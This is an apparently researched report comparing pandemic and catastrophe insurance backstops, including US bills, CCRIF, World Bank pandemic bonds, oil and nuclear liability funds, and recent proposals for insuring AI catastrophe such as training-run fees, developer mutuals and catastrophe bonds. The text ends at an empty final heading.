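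Firms with up to 500 employees would get three months' payroll after a 14-day wait. Insurers would pay 6% of the first $250 billion of claims, or $15 billion, and the government would pay the rest of that layer and all of the next $500 billion. The insurers' share would rise to 12% over 20 years. Businesses would pay a premium only for the insurers' share, so they would get the government's coverage for free.

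Larger companies would buy ordinary policies that covered up to $50 million of their actual losses. A new public reinsurer, Pandemic Re, would take most of the risk and charge for it. The two parts of the proposal would together provide $1.15 trillion in coverage, of which private insurers would at first bear $30 billion, or less than 3%.

Chubb expected about 90% of small firms to buy, because any firm that refused would have to sign away its right to federal pandemic aid. The Committee called this a "Hobbesian choice" and doubted that a government would enforce the waiver under political pressure. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the second matters more, because the waiver won't persuade a business to buy if it expects Congress to rescue it anyway.

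In December 2020, Zurich North America proposed a program in which insurers would have to offer pandemic cover but could choose, for each customer, to pass 90%, 95% or 100% of the risk to a government pool. One weakness is that an insurer could keep some of the risk for accountancy firms and pass on all of it for restaurants. Zurich was unusual in naming a price, which was 2% of the amount insured for firms with fewer than 500 employees. A firm with expenses of $1 million a month could insure 80% of them for three months, or $2.4 million, for $48,000 a year. Ignoring the program's running costs, that rate would break even only if firms claimed the full amount no more than once in 50 years.

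The table shows, in billions of dollars, how five plans would have divided $500 billion of claims, all from small businesses in the plan's first year. For the 2020 bill, it uses the Treasury comparison's estimate that insurers' deductibles would total up to $10 billion.

| | Must insurers offer it? | Who pays for the government's share in advance? | Payout based on | Insurers pay | Government pays |
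|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 bill | Only if they join | Nobody | Actual loss | 34.5 | 465.5 |
| 2021 bill | Yes | Nobody for about five years | Formula for closures, otherwise actual loss | 25 | 475 |
| Business Continuity Protection Program | No, the Treasury sells it | Businesses that buy it | Formula | 0 | 500 |
| Chubb, small firms | Yes | Nobody | Formula | 15 | 485 |
| Zurich | Yes | Businesses, with a federal subsidy | Formula | 0 to 50 | 450 to 500 |

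The government's share never falls below 90%, so the plans differ less in that share than in how they would raise money and pay it out. At $1 trillion of claims, they would also differ in who went unpaid, because the 2020 bill and Chubb's small-business plan were both capped at $750 billion.

### Paying by formula

Most of the plans departed from the usual principle that insurance pays for the actual loss. Under Chubb's formula, a restaurant with a payroll of $50,000 a month would get $150,000, whether the closure cost it $60,000 or $400,000. Insurers call this mismatch between payout and loss basis risk.

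The benefit is that an insurer can send the $150,000 within days of the 14-day wait ending, because it needs only the restaurant's payroll records and proof of a closure order. Under the 2020 bill, it would have had to work out what each restaurant would have earned without a pandemic, the question that British insurers and pubs took to the UK Supreme Court.

Formulas work reasonably well for closures because a government order specifies which businesses must shut and when. An outage of a major AI model could have a similarly clear start and end. A formula would be much harder to write for losses from a model that had been giving subtly wrong advice, because nobody would know which customers had relied on the advice.

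### The European plans

French insurers proposed a scheme called CATEX, short for exceptional catastrophes. It would pay small and medium-sized firms a lump sum if the authorities closed businesses in an area because of an event such as a pandemic, terrorist attack or natural disaster. Firms outside the area could also claim if their trade fell as a result. The lump sum would cover running costs but not salaries or profits. Firms would pay a premium, and insurers and reinsurers offered to bear the first €2 billion of losses if the state reinsurer CCR covered the rest.

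That first layer of €2 billion was four times as large as the one French insurers bear for terrorism, but the OECD's figures suggest that a national lockdown could easily have used it up. About 20 insurers with much of the French market collected €354 million in business interruption premiums in 2019, so the layer equaled more than five years of that income.

The German insurers' association suggested a separate fund in June 2020, with the government paying once the fund ran out. Businesses would finance it through either a compulsory flat levy on certain policies, which would let every business claim, or voluntary premiums based on risk, which would limit claims to those that had paid. Business representatives initially preferred the voluntary version, although Germany's voluntary terrorism insurance had sold far less than expected.

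The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, also considered sharing losses between countries. Under its proposal, insurers and reinsurers would cover the first two layers of losses, national governments the third, and the EU the fourth. An EU layer would make sense if a pandemic hit some members much harder than others, but in a year like 2020 they would all have claimed. A staff paper in February 2021 looked at covering several kinds of systemic risk in one scheme, which would be better diversified than a scheme for pandemics alone.

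The Lloyd's insurance market in London published three designs. One, ReStart, would pool insurers' capacity to cover small firms against further waves of COVID-19, without a government guarantee. Another, Black Swan Re, would reinsure systemic losses of income with a government guarantee, and the industry's share would start small and grow.

Recover Re was the most original of these plans because it offered money for the pandemic then under way as well as for later ones. Businesses would receive help at the start and commit to paying premiums for many years, in effect repaying a loan. The government would guarantee the premiums in case businesses stopped paying, and might have to fund the first payouts. Recover Re was also the only one of the plans that dealt directly with a disaster in the scheme's first year. A separate group of British insurers worked on a public reinsurer, also called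 Pandemic Re.

No European government turned any of these plans into a national scheme during the pandemic. All of the plans would have required businesses to pay a new charge or governments to take on a new liability when both were already short of money.

### Why Congress did not act

The 2020 bill expired without action, according to Kramer Levin's *Reintroduced PRIA Legislation Would Provide Federal Backstop for Future Pandemics*, and the 2021 version expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. The House had held a hearing in November 2020 and the Senate another in July 2021. At the Senate hearing, Chubb's chief executive again argued for sharing the risk (Greenberg, 2021, *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk*).

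Congress had created the terrorism program because insurers, lenders and property owners all wanted much the same thing, but the insurance industry was split on pandemics. Its main trade groups opposed Maloney's bill, while an association of insurance brokers supported it and Chubb had its own plan. Policyholders wanted a program. The Business Continuity Coalition, which represented them, asked for subsidized cover for businesses of all sizes, formula payments to smaller ones and federal reinsurance of 90% to 95%. The program would also have covered canceled events and some liability claims.

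The lack of a private market also weakened the pressure to act. Few lenders had ever demanded pandemic cover, unlike terrorism cover, so its absence didn't stop construction or lending. Neither Maloney's first bill nor Chubb's plan would have paid anything for COVID-19, so neither would have helped a restaurant owner who needed money in the summer of 2020.

Congress aided businesses directly through the Paycheck Protection Program, which made loans to firms with up to 500 employees and forgave the loans if the firms spent the money on payroll and certain other costs. By April 18, 2021, the program had paid out $762 billion, slightly more than the cap in the 2020 insurance bill. A Federal Reserve lending program for larger firms paid out only $16.5 billion.

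In *The Economics of COVID-19* (2021), APCIA preferred "flexible and specifically-tailored government solutions" to a broad insurance program. Direct aid reaches firms that never bought a policy, and Congress can design the aid once it knows what kind of disaster it faces. Chubb replied that programs invented in a crisis are slow, wasteful and unfair.

The evidence only partly supports Chubb's criticism of the Paycheck Protection Program's speed. President Trump signed the law creating the program on March 27, 2020, and lenders began taking applications a week later, about as fast as Chubb's own plan, which had a 14-day wait. Chubb had better grounds for criticizing the program's fraud and poor targeting, though a formula based on payroll would also have paid firms that didn't need the money.

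Insurance could still have saved taxpayers money if businesses had paid for it beforehand. Direct aid was expensive: Marsh McLennan's *Addressing the Protection Gap for Pandemic Risk* projected that government debt in OECD countries, as a share of GDP, would be about 20% higher at the end of 2022 than in 2019. But the 2020 bill would have charged nothing for the federal layer. If insured losses had reached the bill's $750 billion cap, insurers would have paid about $47 billion and taxpayers $703 billion. Taxpayers would have saved only 6% compared with giving out the same amount in grants, and much of the insurers' share would have come from businesses' premiums.

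The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation recommended combining the two approaches, with a modest automatic program to pay businesses in the first weeks and larger aid that Congress would design afterward. This seems the best answer to the disagreement because speed matters most at the start, when Congress knows least, and a small program would limit the cost of getting the formula wrong. The combination would also work for AI if legislators could agree in advance on what counts as the start of an AI catastrophe.

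The 2026 bills to renew the terrorism program don't extend it to pandemics.

### Schemes that did operate

Governments had more success when they insured one activity that they wanted to restart. In 2020 film and television producers in Britain could no longer buy insurance against COVID-19, and without it their financiers and broadcasters wouldn't risk a shoot. In October the government opened the Film and TV Production Restart Scheme, with up to £500 million for productions that had to pause or stop because of the virus. Producers paid a fee to join, and the government compensated them directly for part of their costs, up to £5 million per production. It later extended the scheme into 2022.

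The limits made the promise affordable. The £500 million would have paid for 100 claims even if every one had been for the maximum. The losses were also more independent than those from a lockdown. An infected actor in Cardiff stopped one production, while others in London and Belfast could keep filming. The government also allowed film sets to operate during later lockdowns.

A year later Britain tried something similar for concerts, festivals and conferences. Under the Live Events Reinsurance Scheme, insurers at Lloyd's sold cancellation cover and the government reinsured them, with total cover of more than £750 million. The policy paid only if new legal restrictions forced an event to cancel. It didn't cover an organizer whose headline act caught the virus, or who could sell only half the tickets because of social distancing. Those were the losses organizers still thought likely by the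 autumn of 2021, after the last national lockdown.

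## Sovereign risk pools and cover across borders

Most of the backstops described so far rely on a government that can still borrow after a disaster, and small countries often can't. In 2004, Hurricane Ivan caused damage in Grenada worth about twice the country's annual output. Caribbean governments responded in 2007 by creating a joint insurer, now called CCRIF, to cover their own losses. It has 39 members: 19 Caribbean governments, four Central American ones, 15 power and water companies and one tourist attraction, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026).

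### How countries insure one another

Suppose ten islands each face a 5% chance a year of needing $50 million after a hurricane. Without a pool, each would have to keep $50 million ready, or $500 million in total. If hurricanes strike the islands independently, more than three will need money in only about one year in a thousand, so a shared reserve of $150 million is nearly always enough.

CCRIF applies this idea to countries of different sizes. Each member chooses how much cover to buy and pays a premium based on its own risk. Grenada paid $1.8 million for 2025/26, according to WEE FM's *Grenada Renews Disaster Risk Insurance With CCRIF SPC*. After Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, Grenada's government received $44 million, about 24 times that premium.

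In 2024/25 members paid about $62 million for up to $1.27 billion of cover. CCRIF bears the first $63 million of losses and buys reinsurance for what appears to be the next $345 million or so. It must pay any losses above that, up to about $859 million, from its own reserves. Unlike Pool Re, which can borrow from the British Treasury when its fund runs out, CCRIF has no government to borrow from. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) still puts its probability of default below 0.1%, because CCRIF doesn't expect hurricanes and earthquakes to hit most members in the same year.

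CCRIF was able to withstand a disaster in its first year because donors, including Canada, the European Union and the World Bank, supplied much of its capital. Members also paid joining fees. It started with $70 million of capital and $500 million of cover, according to CCRIF (2024). Between June 2024 and October 2025, it paid out $215 million, almost half of everything it had paid since 2007, and in May 2026 it had $141 million in reserves. That October it owed Panama another $17.4 million after an earthquake, according to *CCRIF to pay US $17.4m to Panama after M7.7 quake* (Evans, 2026).

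Other regions have copied the model with more help from donors. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company, sold its first drought policies in 2014 to Kenya, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal, according to FreshPlaza's *Africa*. Britain and Germany provided its starting capital as an interest-free loan, and the German development bank KfW also helps countries pay premiums. A Pacific pool covers island states against cyclones and earthquakes. The Southeast Asian pool, based in Singapore, at first covered only floods in Laos, so it did not yet spread risk across countries.

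### What Jamaica received after Hurricane Melissa

CCRIF's policies are parametric, so they pay according to measurements, without an inspection of the damage. For a hurricane, CCRIF's computer model uses the storm's track and strength to estimate the wind and storm surge at each place, then applies those estimates to a database of buildings and infrastructure to calculate a loss for the government. If that modeled loss exceeds the policy's attachment point, which works like a deductible, the policy pays a fixed share of the excess up to a limit.

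A hypothetical policy has an attachment point of $200 million and pays 20% of the modeled loss above it, up to a limit of $100 million. For a modeled loss of $550 million, it would pay 20% of $350 million, or $70 million, whatever the repairs cost.

Hurricane Melissa came ashore in western Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with winds of 185 miles per hour. Three days later CCRIF ran its model and announced a payout of $70.8 million, the largest in its history, under a trigger that CCRIF (2025) calls automatic. It advanced $8 million on November 3. The final run on November 6 raised the payout by $1,000, according to CCRIF's *Final Event Briefing* (2025).

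Jamaica's separate rainfall policy took longer because rain is harder to measure. CCRIF's *Covered Area Rainfall Event* (2025) describes six estimates, two from satellites and four from weather simulations. They differed widely. One satellite estimate peaked at 300 to 400 millimeters on the southeastern edge of the island, while one simulation peaked at 1,200 to 1,400 millimeters in the east. CCRIF converted each estimate into a loss and averaged the six. All six passed the threshold, so the policy paid $21.1 million. CCRIF made both payments, totaling $91.9 million, within 14 days of the event.

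The hurricane cost Jamaica $12.23 billion in damage, lost output and extra spending, according to *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026). The table compares that cost with what Jamaica's insurance paid.

| | Payment | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| CCRIF, both policies | $91.9 million | 0.8% |
| Jamaica's catastrophe bond | $150 million | 1.2% |
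| Private insurers, in the first year | about $370 million | 3.0% |

The last figure comes from the Jamaica Observer's *IAJ says 91.1% of Hurricane Melissa claims settled, $59.4 billion paid out* (2026) and excludes some kinds of claim. The amount in the headline is in Jamaican dollars. Private insurers paid four times as much as CCRIF but took up to a year to do so.

CCRIF's stated purpose is to give governments cash before other aid arrives, so it is fairer to compare its payout with the public sector's share of the cost, about $2.5 billion. CCRIF paid 3.7% of that. Adding the payout from Jamaica's catastrophe bond brings the share to almost 10%. Jamaica used the bond money to restore electricity, according to *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration* (Evans, 2026). *Jamaica Buys Its Biggest Storm Bond Yet After Melissa Paid Out* (Martinez, 2026) reports that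 the country has since replaced the bond with a $200 million one.

### When the measurement misses the loss

Like the pandemic formulas, parametric policies carry basis risk, meaning that the payout may not match the loss. In Jamaica, several of the rainfall estimates put the heaviest rain in the east, while the worst flooding was in the center and west. The mismatch made no difference because the whole island was so wet, but in a smaller storm it could have determined whether the policy paid.

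Malawi paid about $5 million for drought cover from African Risk Capacity for the 2015/16 season. In April 2016 it declared a national emergency, with 6.7 million people short of food, but the insurer's model showed that no payout was due. Malawi disputed the result, and a review found that farmers had switched to a different type of crop from the one the model assumed, according to Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*. In November, seven months after the emergency began, the insurer announced a payment of $8.1 million based on the corrected model, or about $1.20 for each person short of food.

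ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* blames "major defects in the model, data and process". But the insurer corrected the error, and Malawi kept buying cover. Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC* reports a payout of at least $14.2 million after a later drought, under policies that treated the country's regions separately. Separate treatment reduces the chance that good rain in one region hides a drought in another.

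Solomon Islands left the Pacific pool after it received no payout for an earthquake and tsunami in 2013 or for floods in 2014. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 because the air pressure at the storm's center was not low enough to trigger it, although CCRIF paid $26.6 million for the same storm.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried the same approach for disease. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, it created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to send money to the poorest countries early enough to stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic. In 2017 the Bank raised $425 million of cover, $320 million through bonds and $105 million through swaps (contracts in which investors promise to pay if a specified event occurs). Japan and Germany paid the premiums, so the covered countries paid nothing.

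The cover had two classes. Class A, $275 million, was mainly for influenza and could lose at most 16.67% of that to a coronavirus. Class B, $150 million, could lose everything, and its bonds paid investors about 11 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, roughly twice what Pool Re's bonds pay. Investors lost money only if an outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks and met conditions on its size, growth and spread between countries.

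The bonds had already paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The facility's separate cash fund did send some help.

COVID-19 met the conditions on March 31, 2020, three months after China reported the outbreak. The eligible countries had 4,653 cases by then, or 0.62% of the world total, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. An earlier calculation had found that the conditions were not met. The firm that did the calculations confirmed the payout on April 16, and on April 27 the facility divided the money among 64 countries, according to the World Bank (2020). The total was $195.84 million, made up of all $150 million of Class B and $45.84 million of Class A. Countries received about $3 million each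 on average, and all the money had reached governments by September 30.

Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told Gulf Times that payouts would be "too expensive, too slow and too small". Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, an investor, replied that the deal had worked well for investors but conceded it had not provided fast funding, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. The money was a grant, so it did not add to the countries' debts.

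Stein's criticism about speed is hard to answer because the facility was supposed to act before an outbreak became a pandemic, but it paid afterward. Investors wanted proof that a disease was spreading, and that proof depended on tests that many poor countries couldn't get. CCRIF can pay within two weeks because meteorologists measure a hurricane as it happens, without help from the damaged country. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

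### What could trigger a payout for AI harm

A country with no frontier AI developers may run its hospitals, banks and power grid on foreign models. After a failure, its government would need cash quickly but would probably wait years for a foreign court to decide who was liable. A parametric policy could avoid that wait because it pays when a measurement crosses a set threshold, whoever is at fault, but someone would have to find a suitable measurement for AI failures.

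The easiest candidate for a payout trigger is an AI model outage. Independent monitors could send test requests to the model every minute, and a policy could pay once the model had been down for, say, 48 hours. The tests would measure the failure at its source but not how much each country depended on the model.

Basing payouts on measured damage could fill part of that gap. A policy might pay $10 million for each day that a country's card payments stayed below 60% of normal. It would pay after an AI-run cyberattack without anyone proving that AI was involved, but it would also pay after a strike or a war, and a government could trigger a payout by shutting down the payment system itself. Requiring both a drop in payments and an outage confirmed from abroad would reduce false payouts but increase missed ones. For an engineered pathogen, the pool could base payouts on cases and deaths, as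 the World Bank did, but would probably face the same delays.

An AI pool might also struggle to keep its model up to date. In Malawi, the model fell out of date because farmers changed crops. Businesses change AI suppliers far more often than farmers change crops, so the pool would need frequent new data on which businesses rely on which suppliers.

Even a perfect trigger would not solve the problem of a worldwide event. If one model failure hit all ten islands in the earlier example, they would need $500 million and have $150 million. If every policy CCRIF sold in 2024/25 had paid in full, its reinsurance and capital would have covered less than half of the total. In a worldwide event, reinsurers would also face claims from everywhere else. A regional pool could therefore help with an attack on one country's power grid but not with the failure of a model that the whole region uses.

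### Who should pay

CCRIF's members pay premiums to cover hurricanes, which are natural hazards. The same kind of pool for AI would charge poor countries for a risk that companies elsewhere create and profit from. Donors could pay the premiums instead, as they did for the pandemic bonds, but then taxpayers in donor countries would be paying for the companies' risk.

Treaties also pool the cost of oil spills across borders. A tanker's owner must pay for a spill, without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An international fund with about 120 member countries can then raise the total to roughly $280 million per spill, and a supplementary fund that some members have joined can raise it to about $1 billion. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the funds, mostly after a spill and according to what the claims require. The international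 fund can pay even when nobody identifies the ship, if the oil clearly came from one.

The fund collects from buyers of oil in its member countries, so it doesn't need shipowners' home countries to join. Member countries also require tankers entering their ports to carry insurance, whatever flag they fly. Countries that import AI could likewise charge a levy on AI sales within their borders and require foreign developers to show proof of insurance, even if the United States and China stayed out. But developers would probably pass on some of the levy to customers, so the importing countries would still bear part of the cost.

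The oil funds also show how low such limits can be. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's insurance and the fund together could pay €171.5 million, little more than a tenth of the damages that Spanish courts later set. If a similar fund for AI charged a 1% levy on $100 billion of sales, it would raise $1 billion a year and take ten years to repay a $10 billion loss. Oil companies keep importing oil after a spill, but governments might ban a model after a catastrophe, which would reduce the levy while the fund still had losses to repay.

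Nuclear treaties go further by making governments share losses with one another. Under the Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, a reactor operator's insurance pays at least €700 million, its own government at least €500 million more, and the member governments together at least another €300 million (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). This small international backstop depends on the treaty holding one operator responsible for each accident. For AI, Tran notes, the company closest to the harm may be a small startup in a poorer country that has built a product on someone else's model and could never pay.

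Tran considers strict liability, shared compensation funds and international risk pooling for AI harm that crosses borders, but deliberately proposes no specific institution. If anyone has published a full design that specifies members, triggers, premiums and limits, it has attracted little notice. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any agreement on liability or insurance hard to negotiate, and worries that public money would cover losses while companies kept the profits.

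## Proposals for a public backstop for AI catastrophe

Proposals for national schemes are further along than international ones, and most of them would make AI companies pay before taxpayers do, an order borrowed from nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a US reactor carries about $500 million of private liability insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators together pay up to about $13 billion. Any government money comes last, and for today's large reactors the Act commits Congress only to decide what further help to give.

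At least five plans apply public insurance to AI. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposed that the government insure developers directly. Two law review articles followed in 2025, Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* and Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Trout and colleagues published their blueprint in July 2026, and CSIS published its recommendations that September.

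| Plan | Who or what it covers | What pays first | What brings in public money | Who funds the public layer | What developers do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Developers that train models above a computing threshold | Nothing | A disaster for which a developer is liable | Developers, through a fee for each training run; taxpayers for the claims | Join, pay the fee and answer a regular survey about risk |
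| Stetler, 2025 | Frontier developers | Compulsory private liability insurance, then an industry pool | A rare, catastrophic event | The federal government | Buy the insurance and meet eligibility rules |
| Henson, 2025 | AI technologies, including those in medicine and transport | Insurance on the nuclear model | Losses that commercial insurers can't price | Premiums from a special pricing model, with government backing | Accept oversight |
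| Trout and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier developers | Private insurers, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds | Losses too large for those layers | The government, perhaps with premiums from the industry | Possibly meet security and disclosure rules |
| CSIS, 2026 | Insurers and developers | Private insurance, then an industry pool | A defined model failure, a set total loss and an official's certification | The federal government | Pay into the pool and keep a share of losses |

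People and groups with an interest in the outcome wrote or funded some of these proposals. Trout, the 2026 blueprint's lead author, works for a company that sells AI insurance. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, paid for the CSIS report, which recommends licensing such auditors.

### Where the private money stops

Stetler's industry pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas nuclear reactor operators pay jointly only when an accident is too large for their insurers. The nuclear arrangement probably suits AI better, because private insurers already sell some cover for small AI losses, and developers' pooled money would do more good above the roughly $50 million where those policies stop. Stetler's pool would, however, get regular practice in handling claims.

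Henson proposes a wider scheme, arguing that AI harm is too unpredictable for ordinary insurance pricing. But most accidents with a self-driving car or a medical tool hurt a few people at a time, and insurers have long experience with crashes and medical mistakes. The case for public money is stronger when one faulty update affects every car of the same model at once.

CSIS prefers the nuclear program's structure to the terrorism program's because it uses industry money before federal money. It mentions private cover of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and credits both figures to the blueprint. But in the blueprint, the $500 million figure describes nuclear insurance, and Trout and colleagues label the proportions of their own AI tower as illustrative. Neither report calculates how large the layers should be.

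CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages. The federal government would first build a database of AI incidents and a national map of the AI losses that insurers exclude, to give Congress some evidence for deciding the program's size. The law would also define in advance what triggers the backstop. As a warning, CSIS cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over $1.4 billion and the meaning of "act of war". They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

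A trigger based on model failure avoids the motive requirement that keeps AI accidents out of the terrorism program. But it could exclude misuse, because a model that helped someone make a pathogen would have done what its user asked. The law would need a separate category for such cases.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because a market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that, if so, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. But even before anyone claimed on the backstop, insurers could take on more AI risk and charge less for it from the day the law passed, while taxpayers carried the risk of the largest losses, as they already do for terrorism.

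### An insurer that AI developers own

The blueprint's private layers include a mutual, an insurer that frontier developers would own and that would cover their catastrophic losses. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), who all work for the same AI insurance company, add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

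The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which nuclear companies own. Each member has a reason to watch the others, because one careless operator can cost them all money.

AI has far fewer companies to share the cost than nuclear power does. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so a $13 billion assessment comes to about $140 million for each. Split among five AI developers, it would be $2.6 billion each. They could perhaps afford that, judging by Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but a larger loss could hit all of them just as customers and governments were turning against the industry. A mutual insurer owned by the five could also write standards that keep out new competitors.

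The blueprint would pair the mutual with shared residual liability, a rule that makes the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer can't. If an accident cost $10 billion and the developer responsible could pay only $3 billion, its competitors would owe the other $7 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that victims could collect more and that competing developers would have a reason to cooperate on safety. Developers might then form a mutual to protect themselves, as many of the largest US law firms have done. The rule would make a careful company help pay for a reckless rival's accident even if it had no power to prevent it, so it makes most sense if members of the mutual can inspect one another.

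### A fee for each training run

Trout's 2024 plan leaves out private insurers so that the government can charge developers directly for the danger they create. Any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. The nuclear program is the example to avoid, because it based its fees on a reactor's maximum power output and so gave operators no reward for running it more safely.

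A risk-based fee requires a probability, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. The government would therefore survey experts, including the developers, perhaps every year. Each expert would estimate the chance of a particular disaster and predict the others' answers. The method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts put a risk above one in 1,000 when the group expected only 15% to do so, those experts would earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they all expect most of the others to do the same.

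Developers would still want to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so that understating the risk would lower only its competitors' fees. The government would also fine developers that colluded, and most respondents would be independent experts.

Suppose the surveyed experts estimate a one in 10,000 chance that a training run causes a $100 billion disaster. The basic fee would equal the expected loss, $10 million. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the risk would save $5 million.

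Trout would spend the fees on public programs, including safety research. Developers would choose which research projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula that favors projects with many backers. A project's total would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing to a single developer's $4 million contribution.

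The fee is therefore closer to a tax on danger than to an insurance premium. Because the money would already have been spent on research, taxpayers would have to cover claims after a disaster. Trout recommends an expiry date or a schedule that shifts more responsibility to developers, and acknowledges that the survey and the funding formula need more testing.

### What bond investors would need to know

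*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes having investors price the risk instead. Developers would issue catastrophe bonds like Pool Re's. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk.

They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top. A developer would then pay 10% to 14% a year, at least about twice what Pool Re pays. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover above $50 billion, which is at least ten times that size.

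*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies the lack of a measurement that could trigger payment. Reti and Weil consider several possible triggers. Court awards are accurate but slow, and an industry-wide total of AI losses would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness across the others. They also consider measurable events, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. One compromise would move the money into escrow after a measured failure and release it once a court confirmed liability. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

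A harder problem is that developers know much more about their models than investors do. Suppose investors should expect to lose 1% a year on one developer's bonds and 5% on another's. Under Reti and Weil's formula, with a multiple of five, the right prices are 6% and 30%. Investors who couldn't tell the developers apart might charge both 18%. The safer developer would be paying three times the right price and might drop out, and investors would then charge the other 30%.

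Reti and Weil propose a public index that would score each developer's safety from independent audits and adjust the developer's payments. Trout and colleagues object that catastrophe bonds can't replace ordinary insurance because they would need much the same costly assessment. Reti and Weil also suggest that unsold bonds would show that AI is riskier than regulators had assumed, but investors might refuse to buy them simply because they couldn't judge the risk. Investors would also worry about losing money on the bonds and on technology shares in the same week, though Reti and Weil think some would offset this by betting against those shares.

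### Copying only the data call

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying only one part of the US terrorism program, the annual exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what they would owe. An AI version would give the government loss estimates for scenarios that have never happened, without giving anyone a guarantee.

They argue that war games already explore AI disasters but don't produce systematic estimates of the losses, whereas insurers estimate losses for a living. They also consider compulsory participation important. More than 700 insurers took part in the Treasury's 2017 exercise, they say, compared with 57 firms in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

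The main doubt is whether the method can cope with an AI disaster that spreads worldwide and sets off others. Carpenter and colleagues answer that insurers already study bioweapons and large cyberattacks, which do similar damage whether or not AI is involved. This is a persuasive reason to think insurers can estimate the size of a loss, but they also need its probability. The Treasury tells them to assume that the attack has happened, so the exercise doesn't measure how likely it is. It also wouldn't weed out far-fetched scenarios, contrary to what Carpenter and colleagues hope, because insurers don't choose the scenario.

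An AI exercise might be most useful for showing which policies would pay. Insurers would have to test their exclusions, and any policy language that neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI, against a specific event before a real one happened. Congress could use the results to set a deductible and a cap, and would lose little if it then decided against a backstop. Trout and colleagues also want the Federal Insurance Office to prompt work on AI scenarios as part of the terrorism program.

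### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Several of the plans rely on insurers to police developers as well as to pay claims. The economic argument is that a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little incentive to prevent larger losses. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets, and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $20 million. It would not pay $50 million a year for a safeguard that removed the danger, although society would gain from it. If the law made the company insure the whole $100 billion, the premium without the safeguard would be at least $100 million, so buying the safeguard would save the company money.

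AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites car insurance as a working example. Insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The article argues for compulsory insurance over the licensed auditors that CSIS recommends, because developers would choose and pay those auditors. CSIS replies that state bills would bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and that an insurer relying on an audit would still have its own money at risk.

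*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives a more cautious answer, based on cases in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they failed. Some insurers have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information that might help someone sue them. Trout concludes that insurers help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish companies that sell them bad products.

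Frontier AI fits that description, but Trout doubts that the benefit would appear by itself. The law would have to require cover only for catastrophes, steer developers toward a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, and bar each developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. Trout thinks a broad requirement to insure everyday claims would work less well. Trout did this research before joining the AI insurance company, which did not pay for it.

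The record of cyber insurance mostly supports the skeptics. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied that record and concluded that regulators should require companies to report AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. But cyber insurers have many customers and rely mainly on questionnaires. A mutual with five members could send engineers to inspect all of them, if the members agreed to inspections funded by their rivals.

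### Could public cover subsidize danger?

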